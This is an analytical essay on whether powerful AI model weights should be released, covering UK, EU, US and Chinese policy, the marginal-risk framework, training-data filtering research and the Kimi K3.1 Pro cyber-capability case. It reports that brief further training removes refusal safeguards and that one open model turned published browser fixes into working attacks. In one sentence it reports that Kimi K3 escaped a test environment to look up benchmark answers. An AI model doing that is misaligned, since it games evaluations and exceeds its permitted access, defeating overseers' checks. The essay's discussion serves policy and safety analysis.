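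The independent tests that the committee wanted before deployment do not fill this gap either. A hospital can arrange such tests, but a man who downloads an image generator to make abuse images is also deploying a model, and he will not have it tested. Elsewhere, the MPs asked for guidance on when developers, deployers and intermediaries are liable for harm. This might make developers more careful about what they publish, but the MPs did not connect it with open source.

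### The case for refusing a general rule

The committee's refusal to choose is easier to defend than the reasons it gave. Compulsory openness would have forced developers to publish even their strongest models, including any that tests had found useful to attackers. A ban on open models would have removed many harmless ones, such as a network that can only score prostate scans. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Lords committee that the government would be very much in favour of open models if they could stay as they were, but he was worried about what the next generation would enable malicious people to do.

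This is an argument for Donelan's position, which the MPs quoted, that the treatment of a model should depend on its capability. They also quoted the UK Government's February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which suggested that testing before release could inform how a developer may deploy a model and what precautions it must take. These two passages contain most of what a policy would need. Developers could publish the weights of weak models freely, but would have to test powerful ones first and hold back any that proved too dangerous. The committee could have recommended this principle, though someone would still have had to decide how dangerous is too dangerous. Its headline was instead about whether the market was diverse enough.

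### What the government said

The Conservative government's February 2024 response also promised close engagement with the open-source community. Donelan (2024) restated the policy in a letter to the Lords committee on 16 May, twelve days before the MPs published their final report. She wrote that the government would promote open-source AI "where it is safe to do so" and try to minimise any harm that new obligations might do to beneficial open projects. The AI Safety Institute would examine both open and closed systems. She did not say who would decide whether a release was safe, or what would happen if a developer disagreed.

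The Labour government replied to the final report in January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin, it promised to consult on binding requirements for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful systems, and relied on the Competition and Markets Authority's digital markets powers to keep AI competitive. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the consultation would cover how to define the models the law should apply to. Such a law would regulate models according to their power, much as Donelan wanted. The phrase "handful of companies" is closer to the committee's paragraph 159 than to its claim of a diverse market.

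Labour leaned towards openness in the public sector. Technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament that February, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan included commitments to open-source AI tools in the public sector where possible. For AI in general, she said the government would carefully balance the benefits of open source against the risks.

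## What is gained and risked when a powerful model's weights are released?

Releasing a model's weights lets many people use a model that only a few companies can afford to build, and some of those people will use it to do harm. The developer cannot reverse the release if the harm is worse than expected. Whoever decides whether to release the weights must therefore estimate in advance what the model would let people do that they could not do already, which is hard to measure.

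### What the developer gives up

A company that offers a closed model can suspend a user's account, add a filter or withdraw the model on the day it discovers a problem. Once it has published the weights, it can ask websites to stop distributing the file, but it cannot revoke existing copies, which people can pass on to each other (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). It also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines.

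Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training comes late and changes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge, so a little further training can remove the refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid existing safeguards. They also found that a protected model's safeguards quickly wore off when they trained it on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a hospital that adapts a model to write discharge letters might disable its safeguards by accident.

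Size limits who can run a model. Many image generators work on a laptop or a phone, which is why the abuse images that worried the Internet Watch Foundation are so hard to stop. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight language model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, well over a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Most people who want to run such a model must rent machines from a cloud company, which can turn them away. This gives governments some control over who runs the largest models, though not enough to stop a hostile state with its own data centre.

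Closed models are not automatically safe either. Kapoor and colleagues warn that users get around the safeguards on these models, and that some developers let customers retrain them.

### What everyone else gains

Researchers need weights to study a model's internal activity, as Nick Cammarata did with an open language model. They also need a model that stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers regularly retire old versions, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them.

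Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but the price difference is plausible, because any cloud company can run an open-weight model and none of them has to recover the cost of training it. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines, like the hospital with the prostate network, also gains privacy, and its supplier cannot later raise the price.

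Researchers cannot learn everything they might want to know from published weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe a political benefit of releasing weights, since people who have them can decide for themselves what the model may do instead of leaving that decision to the developer alone. But the same freedom lets someone remove the model's refusals, so a developer cannot offer the benefit without the risk.

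### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a danger counts against open release only to the extent that release adds to it. They call this addition the marginal risk and assess it in six steps, which they applied to fake sexual images of real people:

1. Name the threat and who is behind it. Here it is mostly individuals making images of people they know or of public figures.
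2. Establish how much of it would happen without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and an older bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Look at existing defences, such as the removal of known images by social media platforms.
4. Find out what open models add. People can adapt them to depict a specific person, and others can then use the adapted model without any expertise.
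5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. It is too late to stop the spread of models that run on a phone, but the authorities can go after specially adapted models and the images themselves.
6. State what is uncertain and what the analysis assumes.

They concluded that open models add considerable risk here. They thought the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps. They acknowledge that this shows only that those studies had not demonstrated an added danger, not that open models are safe.

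Their conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep their advantage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that gives reason to doubt that assumption. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Skilled people could already do this, but if a model can do it cheaply, many more attackers could use each published fix to attack users who have not yet received the update.

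A more basic objection is that each release can raise the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose a novice succeeds at some attack 10% of the time, and regulators allow any release that adds no more than five percentage points. After ten releases that each add five points, the novice succeeds 60% of the time, although every release met the rule and nobody decided that 60% was acceptable.

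Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that blocking a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already available. That is right for a developer deciding about a single model. But a government writing a rule for all future releases should consider the total risk, because the releases it allows become the baseline for the next ones. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete method for deciding on releases, since it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

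### How far behind are open models?

For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days before the release of its weights a publicly available closed model had first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

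The true lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Even so, a lag of months weakens the case for restricting releases. If the British government stopped a company from publishing its model, people would be safer only until a company elsewhere published a similar one. A developer that withholds the weights of a model that is good at hacking likewise gives defenders only a few months to prepare, which is enough time to update a browser but not to replace a hospital's ageing computers.

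However, the lag is short only because a few companies choose to publish their best models. If Moonshot and its main rivals stopped, the lag would grow. Restrictions would therefore achieve much more if China and the United States both adopted them than if Britain acted alone.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer might make release safer by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on all the text. For the most strictly filtered model, a program removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of worrying vocabulary, about 8% of documents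 in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. For a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of this test, the filtered models did about as badly as random guessing, while their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall. When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

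This is the best evidence that developers can build a lasting safeguard into an open-weight model, but the models were small and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody gave it to them. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied documents. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not many for a well-equipped attacker, but they think finding good enough training material would be harder.

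They also suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Hacking is harder to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming skill, which developers need to keep in models they want to sell to programmers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test case

Moonshot AI took a similar approach to hacking. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot removed security-related material from the later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, it did not retrain the underlying model from scratch.

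The company measured the effect with its own test, in which a model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks. How dangerous that looks depends on what it is compared with.

| Compared with | Score | Released K3.1 Pro (81%) |
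|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |

On this test, K3.1 Pro adds no risk compared with DeepSeek's model, but it adds a great deal compared with Moonshot's previous model, K3. Removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but that was enough to move the score from above DeepSeek's to below it.

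Moonshot also set the threshold. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is better than no threshold, and few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. But the threshold rises whenever closed models improve, so it puts no fixed limit on cyber capability. Open models are usually some months behind closed ones, so the threshold would seldom block a release.

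NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented the results of joint British and American government testing of the predecessor, K3, in July. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. That was reassuring about K3 as Moonshot had released it, but three months later Moonshot had trained the same underlying model to solve 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test. Anyone else with K3's weights could have attempted this, though few have the computing power. A test of an open-weight model should therefore cover what a capable outsider could train it to do, as well as what it does on release.

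Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. In that time, a bad result from an independent tester could have stopped the release. If one came now, Moonshot could only stop distributing the file and ask cloud companies to do the same, while software makers hurried to fix whatever the model could attack. Constantin mentions that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can try to train this behaviour out of later models, but not out of the copies of K3 that people already have.

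### What governments allow

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some technical documentation requirements if they publish the weights and allow people to use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

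The number of operations used to train a model is easy to check but a poor guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. GPT-4 is therefore over the limit and Kimi K2.5 under it, even though Kimi K2.5 scores far higher on Epoch AI's index of ability. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, and it may often need to do so for open-weight models.

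The American government encourages open models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned away from the Biden administration's focus on closed models by treating open-source AI as a way to spread American technology and influence. The plan let developers decide whether to release their models openly. Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it".

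China may end up with more control over open-weight models because several of the leading developers are Chinese. Draft export controls it published in October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. But AsiaOne reported that month, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt and that open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The controls' effect on open-weight models will depend largely on whether officials count a general model that is good at hacking as a hacking tool.

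Britain has no comparable rule. Labour promised a consultation in January 2025, but no AI bill has followed. Business Quarter reports that a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Ministers still deal with open source case by case. The AI Security Institute can test a model like Kimi K3, but no law lets it stop a company from publishing one.

### Openness as national influence

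The Tony Blair Institute thinks countries like Britain should embrace open source because they cannot compete with the few American and Chinese companies that build the leading models. It expects most of the economic value to come from applying AI, so it wants governments to train people to adapt open models, maintain shared software, build valuable national datasets and use public purchasing to support open standards. If other countries adopt these tools and standards, Britain gains influence without having built the underlying model. The institute has also called for a UK Open-Source AI Lab.

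The institute acknowledges that this plan has limits. It considers national models built from scratch a poor use of money because they soon fall behind, and it accepts that open models leave countries dependent on foreign chips and cloud companies. It also reports that Chinese models recently accounted for 50 to 60% of new open-model adoption, so a country that relies on open models may be replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones. Chatham House likewise thinks foreign open models are significantly better for such countries than foreign closed ones, but can still make them dependent. The institute's main example of how value comes from the tools around a model is Claude Code, a coding product from Anthropic, which keeps its models closed.

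The best case against release is compatible with nearly all of this. Britain can adapt models, share tools and set standards using weights that are already public, so the institute's plan does not require anyone to publish a more dangerous model. Limited access for selected researchers and hospitals would provide some of the other benefits. A developer that waits too long can correct the mistake by publishing, after people have lost some months of use, but nobody can correct a release that came too early, and the people it harms may have had no say.

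Waiting to release a model's weights achieves little when an equally capable model is already public, because it delays the benefits without preventing the harm. Waiting matters most when the model would be more capable than every open one. On Moonshot's own figures, the version of K3.1 Pro that it chose not to release would have surpassed every open model by about five points.
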